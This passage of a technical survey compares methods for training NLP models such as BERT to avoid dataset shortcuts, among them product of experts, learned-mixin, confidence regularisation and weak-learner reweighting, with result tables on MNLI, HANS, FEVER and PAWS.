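No bias-only model can help if the shortcut gives the correct label for every training example. He and colleagues put the name of a label at the start of each SNLI hypothesis and varied how often it was the correct one. When 90% of the training examples had the correct label name and the rest had a random one, ordinary training lost about 20 points on a test with random names, while residual fitting lost at most about 5. When all the names were correct, both methods did no better than guessing. A bias-only model that is always right leaves a gradient of zero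 on every example, so only new data can help.

### Learned-mixin

The product of experts assumes that the shortcut is equally reliable regardless of the rest of the example. If the main model can detect when the shortcut is unreliable, it may learn to cancel the bias-only model's prediction. It will then still make this correction after training, when the bias-only model has been removed.

Clark and colleagues tested this with a synthetic shortcut in MNLI. In 80% of the training examples, the first token of the hypothesis matched the label nine times out of ten, and the last token was "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The bias-only model saw only the first token, so it relied on that token equally in both cases. The main model also saw the last token, and learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected error when that token was "1". On test examples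 ending in "1", the main model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for a model that ignored the first token.

Their solution, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much the bias-only model counts for each example:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\log p + g(x)\log b\bigr), \qquad g(x) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{w \cdot h}\bigr)$$

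Here $h$ is the main model's final hidden vector for the example, and $w$ is a learned vector. The formula for $g$ keeps it positive, so the ensemble cannot reverse the shortcut. The method is equivalent to the product of experts when $g$ is 1 and to ordinary training when $g$ is 0. In the synthetic test, $g$ averaged 1.91 where the token was informative and 0.00 where it was random. The label indicated by the token then got an average probability of 34.5%, almost exactly what it should be.

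The next table gives accuracy when the added tokens are random at test time. "Indicator" is a token that matches the label 80% of the time, "excluder" is the token that rules out a label, and "dependent" is the test just described. The main model here was a recurrent network similar to ESIM.

| Training (accuracy, %) | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
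| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Learned-mixin has a loophole. The main model can learn the shortcut itself and set $g$ to zero, which turns the method back into ordinary training. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

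$$R = \lambda\, H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\bigr)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. Since $g = 0$ makes the bias-only part of the ensemble uniform, the penalty pushes $g$ upwards. This version is called Learned-Mixin +H. Its disadvantage is that Clark and colleagues had to choose the weight $\lambda$ on the test sets.

### Confidence regularisation

All these losses reduce what the main model learns from examples that the shortcut solves. Utama and colleagues wanted it to keep learning from them, but with less confidence. Their method, confidence regularisation, adds a third model:

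1. Train a teacher, a model of the same type as the main model, in the ordinary way.
2. Train a bias-only model and note the probability $b_y$ that it gives the correct label of each training example.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities $q$ according to $b_y$:

$$s_k = \frac{q_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,1-b_y}}$$

4. Train the main model to reproduce the flattened probabilities instead of the original labels, with the loss $-\sum_k s_k \log p_k$.

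If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the exponent is 0 and the target is uniform. If it gives that label a probability of 0, the exponent is 1 and the target equals the teacher's prediction. Suppose the teacher gives contradiction 0.95 and the other labels 0.025 each. When contradiction is correct and $b_y$ is 0.9, the target for contradiction falls to 0.42, with 0.29 for each of the others. Contradiction is still the most likely label, so training on the example still favors the correct label. When entailment is correct, with $b_y$ at 0.05 and a teacher probability of 0.95 for entailment, the target for entailment is 0.94.

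The method has no strength setting to tune and computes its targets in a single pass over the data, but it requires training BERT twice.

Both parts of the method contribute. Copying the teacher without flattening raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, even though the teacher relied on the shortcut. Using the flattened probability of the correct label only as a weight gave 65.3%, and the full method gave 69.1%. The full method also reduced the average gap between BERT's confidence and its accuracy on matched MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points, while the gap was 7.7 points with the product of experts and 9.9 with learned-mixin.

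### Results for BERT on inference and fact verification

The next table shows average accuracy on HANS and accuracy on matched MNLI. All the bias-only models use overlap features. Clark and colleagues averaged eight runs, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged four. Utama and colleagues averaged five, but their MNLI figures are test scores from a single run.

| Study | Training (accuracy, %) | HANS | Change | MNLI | Change |
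|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.4 | – | 84.2 | – |
| | Reweighting | 69.2 | +6.8 | 83.5 | −0.7 |
| | Product of experts | 67.9 | +5.5 | 83.0 | −1.3 |
| | Learned-mixin | 64.0 | +1.6 | 84.3 | +0.1 |
| | Learned-Mixin +H | 66.2 | +3.8 | 84.0 | −0.3 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.9 | – | 84.5 | – |
| | Product of experts | 66.3 | +4.4 | 84.2 | −0.3 |
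| | Debiased focal loss | 69.3 | +7.4 | 84.0 | −0.6 |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.1 | – | 84.6 | – |
| | Product of experts | 69.2 | +8.1 | 83.0 | −1.6 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | +8.0 | 84.7 | +0.1 |

Reweighting, focal loss and confidence regularisation all reached about 69% accuracy on HANS, as did the product of experts in one of its three trials. Results vary too much between training runs to rank these methods by HANS accuracy alone. The clearest difference is that confidence regularisation achieved its gain without losing accuracy on MNLI. Learned-mixin gained least on this natural shortcut, although it was the most successful method on synthetic ones.

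The models differ widely in the errors behind these averages. Clark and colleagues' product of experts scored 65% on entailed HANS examples and 71% on the others. Reweighting scored 78% and 61%, while Learned-Mixin +H scored 96% and 36%. So Learned-Mixin +H, the more complicated ensemble, mostly kept BERT's tendency to predict entailment. Utama and colleagues' HANS scores combine the two halves, so confidence regularisation can't be compared in this respect.

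Utama and colleagues also found that most of the additional errors a model made on MNLI after training with the product of experts were on examples that the bias-only model could solve. Putting the bias-only model back into the ensemble at test time restored BERT's original accuracy on MNLI, but also its poor performance on HANS.

For FEVER, the bias-only model receives only the claim as input. For comparison, the table includes an earlier method by Schuster and colleagues, which reweights the dataset differently, so that phrases in the claims no longer predict the label.

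| Study | Training (accuracy, %) | FEVER-Symmetric | Change | FEVER | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 56.5 | – | 86.0 | – |
| | Product of experts | 66.3 | +9.8 | 86.5 | +0.5 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 64.0 | +7.5 | 83.1 | −2.9 |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 57.9 | – | 85.8 | – |
| | Phrase reweighting | 61.7 | +3.8 | 85.5 | −0.3 |
| | Product of experts | 61.7 | +3.8 | 83.3 | −2.5 |
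| | Learned-mixin | 60.4 | +2.5 | 83.1 | −2.7 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 60.5 | +2.6 | 86.4 | +0.6 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that the product of experts gave a gain of almost ten points with no accompanying loss, while Utama and colleagues found a gain of under four points and a loss of 2.5. The two studies used different implementations and bias-only models, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give no spread between runs for FEVER, so the larger figure needs confirmation. On a second version of the challenge set, Utama and colleagues found gains of only 0.5 to 2.1 points, with phrase reweighting again giving the largest.

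Comparisons across papers can be misleading. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* lists the product-of-experts score of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues next to its own untreated baseline of 63.1%, which makes the gain look like 3.1 points instead of 9.8. The higher baseline probably comes from the second version of the test.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against hypothesis cues in SNLI. The product of experts raised accuracy on the hard subset from 80.5% to 82.2% and lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 0.4 points. Focal loss raised hard-subset accuracy to 83.0% but lowered overall accuracy by 1.0 point. In the same experiment with InferSent, an older recurrent model, focal loss overcorrected. It raised accuracy on the hard subset from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 84.2% to 73.5%. Since the hard subset is a third of the test set, accuracy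 on the easy examples must have dropped from about 92% to 74%. The product of experts reached 73.7% on the hard subset and about 84% on the easy examples.

### Paraphrases, where the shortcut covers most of the data

QQP is harder because word overlap alone is enough to solve almost 80% of its training examples. Utama and colleagues found that their bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of QQP, compared with 12% of MNLI. Confidence regularisation then makes most targets nearly uniform, which leaves the main model little to learn from.

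| Training (accuracy, %) | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

When paraphrases and non-paraphrases in PAWS are weighted equally, average accuracy rises from 53% to 55% with confidence regularisation, 60% with the product of experts and 61% with learned-mixin. Utama and colleagues regard confidence regularisation, their own method, as a better balance because it preserves accuracy on paraphrases. All three methods still misclassify about half or more of the non-paraphrases.

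The method is more useful when the training set includes a small number of counterexamples. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS examples to the QQP training set, ordinary BERT scored 71.6% on the remaining PAWS examples, and BERT with confidence regularisation scored 77.1%. Adding counterexamples and debiasing can therefore work together, and new examples may be necessary when a shortcut works on most of a dataset.

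### Switching off weights

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) reviewed these losses in *Debiasing Masks* and concluded that none is clearly superior. Their own method uses a debiasing loss to learn which weights of a fine-tuned BERT to switch off, without changing the values of the weights. The mask takes little memory, and users can turn it on or off, or keep several masks for different shortcuts.

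With a hypothesis-only bias model, accuracy on entailed MNLI examples with a negation word in the hypothesis rose only from 78.5% to 79.0%, while accuracy on the whole development set fell from 84.4% to 82.9%. Finding a mask also took 12 epochs of training. The method is convenient, but for this known shortcut the small gain hardly justifies the training time and the loss of overall accuracy.

### Question answering

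In extractive question answering, the labels are the start and end positions of the answer in the paragraph, so Clark and colleagues combine the main model with the bias-only model separately for each position. For SQuAD, their bias-only model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight, and assigns that score to every token in the sentence.

They also built a new test from the trivia questions in TriviaQA. They removed all questions about locations from the training set and tested on those alone, then did the same with questions about people. A model trained this way may learn that locations, or people, are never the answer. The bias-only model is given only whether each token is part of a name and, if so, what type of name.

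The main model in all these experiments was a modified BiDAF, not BERT. The SQuAD scores are F1, and the TriviaQA scores are exact match.

| Training | AddSent | AddOneSent | Ordinary SQuAD | TriviaQA, locations unseen | TriviaQA, people unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| Reweighting | 42.7 | 53.8 | 80.5 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Product of experts | 44.4 | 55.7 | 78.2 | 44.4 | 40.6 |
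| Learned-mixin | 42.0 | 53.5 | 80.5 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 48.3 | 58.3 | 74.1 | 47.8 | 44.4 |

Reweighting, which did best on HANS in the same paper, has almost no effect in the SQuAD experiment. Learned-mixin also fails without the entropy penalty. In another version of the experiment, $g$ averaged 5.16 with the penalty and 0.13 without it, so the ensemble without the penalty was close to ordinary training.

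On SQuAD, Learned-Mixin +H gained 5.8 points on AddSent but lost 6.5 on ordinary questions. Training a similar reader on Wang and Bansal's varied distractor sentences had brought a gain of more than 30 points and a loss of 1.2. The comparison favours the added data because it closely resembles the test, whereas the bias-only model needs no distractors. Still, adding realistic counterexamples is the better first option for anyone who can generate them.

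On TriviaQA, the loss on ordinary questions was smaller. Learned-Mixin +H gained 6.5 points on unseen location questions and lost 1.5 on ordinary ones. On questions about people, it gained 4.7 and lost 0.4. The choice of penalty weight probably makes these figures too favourable, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with BERT as the reader.

### Removing the shortcut from the encoder

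A more drastic approach is to remove the information from the encoder's vectors altogether. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tried this on InferSent, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. An additional classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone. Its own parameters learn in the usual way, but its gradient changes sign on the way back into the encoder. The encoder therefore follows

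$$\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{NLI}} - \lambda\, \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{adversary}}$$

which improves the main classifier's predictions and worsens the adversary's.

Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SNLI and from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard subset, where the method should have helped. A variant that paired some hypotheses with random premises and reversed the gradient for those examples did far worse, with 78.3% on SNLI and 55.6% on the hard subset.

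The encoder's hypothesis vectors also still contained the cues. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on these vectors, the classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Training had made the cues hard for one particular adversary to use, but another classifier could still use them. Even with random encoder weights, a classifier reached 63% accuracy, because the word vectors the encoder starts from already carry the cues.

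Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used up to 20 adversaries at once. With 2,048-dimensional hypothesis vectors, a new linear classifier reached 62% accuracy after training against one adversary, but only 53% after training against 20. Training against 20 adversaries raised accuracy on the hard subset by 1.6 points over ordinary training (p = 0.015), while a single adversary raised it by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In the same comparison, the product of experts raised hard-subset accuracy by 4.2 points but lowered accuracy on SNLI as a whole by 3.9 points, whereas the 20 adversaries raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

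Training the encoder against ten linear adversaries still did not remove the hypothesis cues completely. A new linear classifier then reached 56% accuracy, but a non-linear one reached 66%, as much as a linear classifier gets from an untreated encoder. Complete removal might not be desirable anyway. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues object that words that act as cues, such as "nobody", also carry meaning that the task requires.

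A further obstacle with BERT is that it reads both sentences together, so there is no separate hypothesis vector from which to remove the cue.

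## Training against shortcuts nobody has identified

Building a bias-only model requires knowing the shortcut. When nobody has identified it, a weak learner can replace the bias-only model. The weak learner receives the whole input but has too little training data, or too few parameters, to learn much more than surface patterns. If it is confident and right about an example, a shortcut was presumably enough, so the main model learns less from that example. This only works if shortcuts are easier to learn than the task itself.

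### A copy of BERT trained on very little data

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych first tested this assumption with the artificial shortcut from the section on measurement. They added a number to the start of 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI, and the number usually stood for the correct label. Early in fine-tuning, BERT classified almost every test example correctly when the number was right and almost none when it was wrong.

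An early checkpoint relies on the shortcut, but its predictions are not confident enough to be useful. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT scored 93% when the number was right and 5% when it was wrong, but it gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4. Example reweighting would then give a weight of 0.6 (one minus 0.4) to an example it got right and about 0.7 to one it got wrong. Three passes over 2,000 examples gave similar accuracies, 98% and 8%, with much more confident predictions.

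The procedure for real datasets follows from this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the main model on a small random sample. Utama and colleagues tried 500 to 2,000 examples and one to five epochs.
2. Accept the copy if it classifies 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and gives more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. For MNLI, this took 2,000 examples and three epochs, and for QQP 500 examples and four epochs.
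3. Record the copy's probabilities for the remaining training examples.
4. Train the main model with reweighting, the product of experts or confidence regularisation, using these probabilities instead of those of a bias-only model.

The acceptance test needs no challenge set, but its accuracy range is somewhat arbitrary. On MNLI, 60% is far above the one third that guessing gives, but on QQP, which has only two labels, guessing already gives at least half.

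Utama and colleagues tested how stable the first step was by training ten copies on different samples of MNLI. The copies scored 79% to 85% on examples that a word-overlap model could solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. They scored 72% to 77% on examples that a hypothesis-only model could solve and 48% to 50% on the rest. The copies had therefore learned both shortcuts. Occasionally a copy learned nothing and stayed at 33%, which is easy to notice and fix with a new sample.

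### Annealing

A weak learner that captures several shortcuts reduces the weight of more examples than a bias-only model does, and the main model has less left to learn from. Annealing gradually restores these examples. At step $t$ of $T$, it flattens the weak learner's probabilities $b_k$:

$$b_k^{(t)} = \frac{b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-a)$$

The exponent $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at the start of training to $a$ at the end. Suppose the weak learner gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the other two labels 0.025 each. With $a = 0.8$, the value in the main experiments, the 0.95 falls to 0.90 by the end of training, so the example's weight under reweighting doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. With $a = 0$, the three labels end up with equal probabilities, so every example ends up with the same weight.

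The next table gives averages over five runs for the models trained with the weak learner. MNLI, HANS and FEVER scores are accuracies. QQP and PAWS scores are F1 for each class, so they cannot be compared with the accuracies given earlier. The rows marked "known" use a bias-only model for word overlap, and their MNLI and HANS scores come from earlier papers.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
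|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 | 85.6 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting, known | 83.5 | 69.2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 49.7 | 51.2 | – | – |
| Reweighting, weak learner | 81.4 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| Reweighting, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 88.6 | 46.4 | 61.8 | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Product of experts, known | 82.9 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 91.4 | 50.3 | 61.2 | – | – |
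| Product of experts, weak learner | 80.7 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| Product of experts, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 80.7 | 89.3 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 |
| Confidence regularisation, known | 84.5 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 30.9 | – | – |
| Confidence regularisation, weak learner | 83.9 | 67.7 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 49.2 | 33.1 | 87.9 | 66.1 |
| Confidence regularisation, annealed | 84.3 | 67.1 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 28.7 | 87.6 | 66.0 |

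The weak learner works about as well on HANS as features designed for word overlap, but it has a much stronger effect on Quora question pairs (QQP). Reweighting raises F1 on PAWS non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.9 but lowers F1 on QQP paraphrases from 87.9 to 75.7. Annealing recovers less than a third of that loss and reduces the PAWS gain by eight points. With confidence regularisation, both the gain on PAWS and the loss on QQP are much smaller.

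Too much annealing cancels the benefit of debiasing. On PAWS, Utama and colleagues found a reasonable trade-off down to $a = 0.6$, but at $a = 0$ the model performed the same as with ordinary training. It learned the shortcut even though the easy examples regained their full weight only at the end of training.

### Weak learners with few parameters

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limit the weak learner's size instead of its training data. They train TinyBERT, which has two layers and about 4 million parameters, on the whole dataset. It reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS, it gets 99.8% of the entailed examples right but only 0.4% of the others, so it almost always follows the overlap rule.

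The team also sorted 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT had misclassified with high confidence. TinyBERT had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of those the two sentences shared at least five words. TinyBERT had therefore learned the two best-known shortcuts without anyone specifying them in advance. The researchers also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction, a cue they had not been looking for.

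They then trained BERT-base in a product of experts with TinyBERT. A second version adds the ordinary loss, multiplied by 0.3, so that the main model still learns from the easy examples. The scores are averages over six runs.

| Training (accuracy, %) | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, others | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
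| Product of experts and ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

Average HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8% and 67.9%, respectively. Accuracy on the hard subset, which tests hypothesis cues, hardly changed, even though TinyBERT had clearly learned the negation cue. On SQuAD, the version with the ordinary loss raised BERT's F1 on AddSent from 54.0 to 56.8 and lowered ordinary F1 from 88.7 to 86.5. The pure product of experts did worse on both, gaining one point on AddSent and losing almost six on ordinary F1.

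The weak learner has to be very weak. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS examples but only 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The weak learner classified so much of the training set correctly that the main model learned almost entirely from its errors, and so learned to contradict it.

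### Training the two models together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, had a similar problem when they trained a small model in advance and froze it. Their earlier ensemble method then always gave poor results, sometimes close to chance, because the small model had learned much of the task along with the shortcuts. They instead trained the small and large models together, using the ensemble's loss plus 0.2 times the small model's loss. The extra term encourages the ensemble to use the small model for simple patterns, while only the large model can represent the complex ones.

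To keep the large model from learning the simple patterns too, the method requires the two models' features to be independent given the label, as the product of experts assumes. In every batch, it fits a small classifier to each model's output, training each classifier to predict the label as well as it can alone, and then combines the two predictions as a product of experts. Information that both models use then counts twice. For example, with two equally common labels, a cue that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1. If both models use it, the ensemble gives odds of 81 to 1, which is far too confident. Training can therefore lower the loss by removing the cue from one model.

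For MNLI, the small model was a bag-of-words network and the large one was BERT-base. Over ten runs, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on the hard subset and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, but fell from 84.3% to 83.3% on the ordinary mismatched set. Without the independence step, the method scored 77.2% on the hard subset and 64.3% on HANS, so nearly all of the gain came from training the two models together. The independence step mattered far more in visual question answering, where accuracy on the challenge set was 66.1% with it and 37.3% without it.

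### First-pass errors and forgotten examples

A simpler method is to train an ordinary model and see what it gets wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in two stages:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way but stop early, and collect the training examples it misclassifies, the error set $E$.
2. Train a new model on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated $\lambda$ times:

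$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

They tested the method on the MNLI and CivilComments groups described earlier and compared it with group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

| Training (accuracy, %) | MNLI, mean | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, mean | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4 | 67.9 | 92.6 | 57.4 |
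| Just Train Twice | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

On CivilComments, the method nearly matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy and loses less mean accuracy. On MNLI, it gains half as much worst-group accuracy as group DRO and loses almost four times as much mean accuracy, because most of the examples it repeats do nothing directly against the negation shortcut. About 96% of the error set has no negation word, as calculated from the published figures for all six groups and their sizes. The worst group, neutral examples with a negation word, makes up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set.

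In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues select examples by tracking the model over the course of training instead of at a single checkpoint. They train on the whole dataset and note the "forgettable" examples, which the model either got right and later wrong, or never got right. They then fine-tune the trained model again on these examples alone. The method improved BERT and XLNet, another pre-trained model, on all three of their challenge sets.

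### Learned weights

Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, let a second network choose the weights. This auxiliary network $g_\phi$ sees an example and its label and outputs a weight. The main model adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss, while the auxiliary adjusts $\phi$ to raise it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_i g_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

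The main model first trains normally for three epochs, so that it learns the shortcuts and counterexamples can be identified by their losses. Training then alternates between the main model and the auxiliary network in every batch. The auxiliary has three layers and takes only the average of the word vectors as input, which limits its ability to single out individual examples. The method rescales the example weights in each batch to average 1, then adds 1 to each so that no example drops out completely.

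This limit may be important. On a dataset of bird pictures, Liu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.1% when they recomputed the error set every ten epochs instead of keeping it fixed. The minimax weights change at every step, but they probably fluctuate less than a list of the latest errors because they depend on broad patterns of words and labels.

The table compares four of these methods for BERT-base. Korakakis and Vlachos ran the ordinary and minimax training themselves, five times each, and took the other scores from the original papers.

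| Method (accuracy, %) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 62.6 | 85.7 | 55.1 | 90.8 | 36.0 |
| BERT trained on little data, reweighting with annealing | 82.3 | 69.7 | – | – | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| TinyBERT, product of experts and ordinary loss | 83.2 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 57.9 | – | – |
| Forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 | 87.1 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 48.8 |
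| Minimax | 83.6 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 87.9 | 53.7 |

Minimax training scores best on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, and its ten-point gain on HANS is large enough to be convincing over five runs. The other differences in the HANS column are too small to rank the methods, especially across papers. The HANS scores also combine the entailed and non-entailed halves.

### Hard examples are not always counterexamples

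A weak learner fails on counterexamples to its shortcuts, but also on examples that are simply difficult and on mislabeled ones. A mislabeled example is particularly likely to look like a counterexample, because the surface of the text usually points to the true label. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and the weak learner gets two thirds of the training set right, always with 95% confidence. If its errors include all the mislabeled examples, reweighting raises their share of the total weight from 2% to about 5.5%. Methods that train only on errors, or repeat them many times, can increase this share further. It is therefore sensible to check a sample of the highest-weighted examples by hand.

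The opposite error is to treat every easy example as a product of the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether the main model really solves these examples in the same way as the weak one. They took validation examples that both models got right, removed one token at a time, and measured how far the score of the correct label fell:

$$e(x_j) = f(x)_y - f(x \text{ without } x_j)_y$$

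This gives each model a list of token effects for every example. A low cosine similarity between the two lists means the models relied on different words. To find a cut-off, two people judged 1,000 pairs of lists, and their judgements agreed closely with the similarity scores.

On MNLI, BERT-base relied on different words from the weak model in 32% of the easy examples, whether the weak model was TinyBERT or a hypothesis-only BERT. On FEVER, the share was about a third with a claim-only model and nearly half with TinyBERT. In one contradiction, the weak model relied mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked". Most of the differences on FEVER were in supported claims. For refuted claims, BERT usually relied on the same cues as the weak model, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest taking the label into account when setting weights.

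They conclude that reducing the weight of all easy examples wastes training data. The experiment supports this only in part because, as they acknowledge, a model that relies on different words may just be using a different shortcut. Training results suggest that easy examples matter mainly for in-distribution accuracy. When Korakakis and Vlachos let the weights of easy examples fall to zero, scores on the challenge sets stayed about the same, but in-distribution accuracy fell much further.

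### Comparing how the two models reach an answer

Two years later, the same researchers built this comparison into the loss. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, use the product of experts when the two models rely on the same words, and the ordinary loss when they don't. During training, they measure the importance of each token by multiplying its input vector by the gradient of the prediction, and then compute the cosine similarity $\rho$ between the two models. The loss is

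$$L = \rho^{*} L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,(1-\rho^{*})\,L_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad \rho^{*} = \rho^{\,\hat{p}_y^{\,\beta}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_y$ is the probability that the ensemble gives the correct label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. The exponent makes the similarity matter only when the ensemble is right. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.95 for the correct label gives $\rho^{*} = 0.22$. The ordinary loss then dominates, so the main model can still learn from the example. If the probability is only 0.1, $\rho^{*}$ rises to 0.85, and the product of experts trains the main model to correct the weak one.

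The team reran the earlier methods using their published code and often got results quite different from those reported. Each score below is an average over six runs. The weak learner is TinyBERT, except for the FEVER scores in the last two rows, where it is a claim-only BERT.

| Training (accuracy, %) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
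| Product of experts | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
| Product of experts and ordinary loss | 83.3 | 66.6 | 85.3 | 62.6 |
| The same, with the claim-only model | – | – | 86.1 | 65.2 |
| With attribution similarity | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

When models are trained on MNLI, the method matches the product of experts on HANS and loses 1.7 fewer points on ordinary examples. On FEVER, more of the improvement over earlier methods comes from the claim-only model than from the similarity, and using a claim-only model requires knowing where the shortcut lies. The similarity adds 1.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric, with a standard error of about 1.2, so that part of the gain is uncertain.

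### The shortcut often returns when choosing settings

Many of these methods use no information about the shortcut during training, but researchers still use it to choose the settings. Clark and colleagues chose the 0.2 in their loss using challenge development sets, although they kept the same value for every task. Liu and colleagues needed a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on one of their two image datasets and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the other.

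Honda, Oka and colleagues, in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024), reran several methods, using only ordinary validation data to select checkpoints and the annealing setting. They believe the original experiments tuned that setting on challenge data, although Utama and colleagues report using only training data. The table shows two of these methods and Honda and colleagues' own, a mixture of experts.

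| Training (accuracy, %) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 55.2 | 91.5 | 36.7 | 86.7 | 58.5 |
| Confidence regularisation, weak learner | 84.5 | 63.7 | 90.5 | 31.0 | 87.1 | 59.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.7 | 57.3 | 89.4 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 53.0 |
| Mixture of experts | 84.4 | 59.4 | 91.4 | 34.9 | 87.0 | 58.9 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 83.0 | 63.6 | 89.1 | 47.0 | 87.6 | 62.2 |
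| Mixture, worst case | 81.0 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 55.7 | 85.3 | 61.8 |

Confidence regularisation still helps on HANS, but it worsens performance on PAWS. Just Train Twice loses most of its benefit, gaining two points on HANS and doing worse than ordinary training on all the other tests.

FEVER's training set has two supported claims for every refuted one, but the two are equally common in the development and symmetric sets. A method that only balanced the loss across labels scored 62.1% on FEVER-Symmetric, matching the best result in the table. Part of an apparent debiasing gain on this test may therefore come from the change in label frequencies.

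### Deciding after training

The mixture of experts doesn't try to remove shortcuts during training. Honda and colleagues put 10 or 15 small classifiers, the experts, on top of one BERT encoder, along with a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given input:

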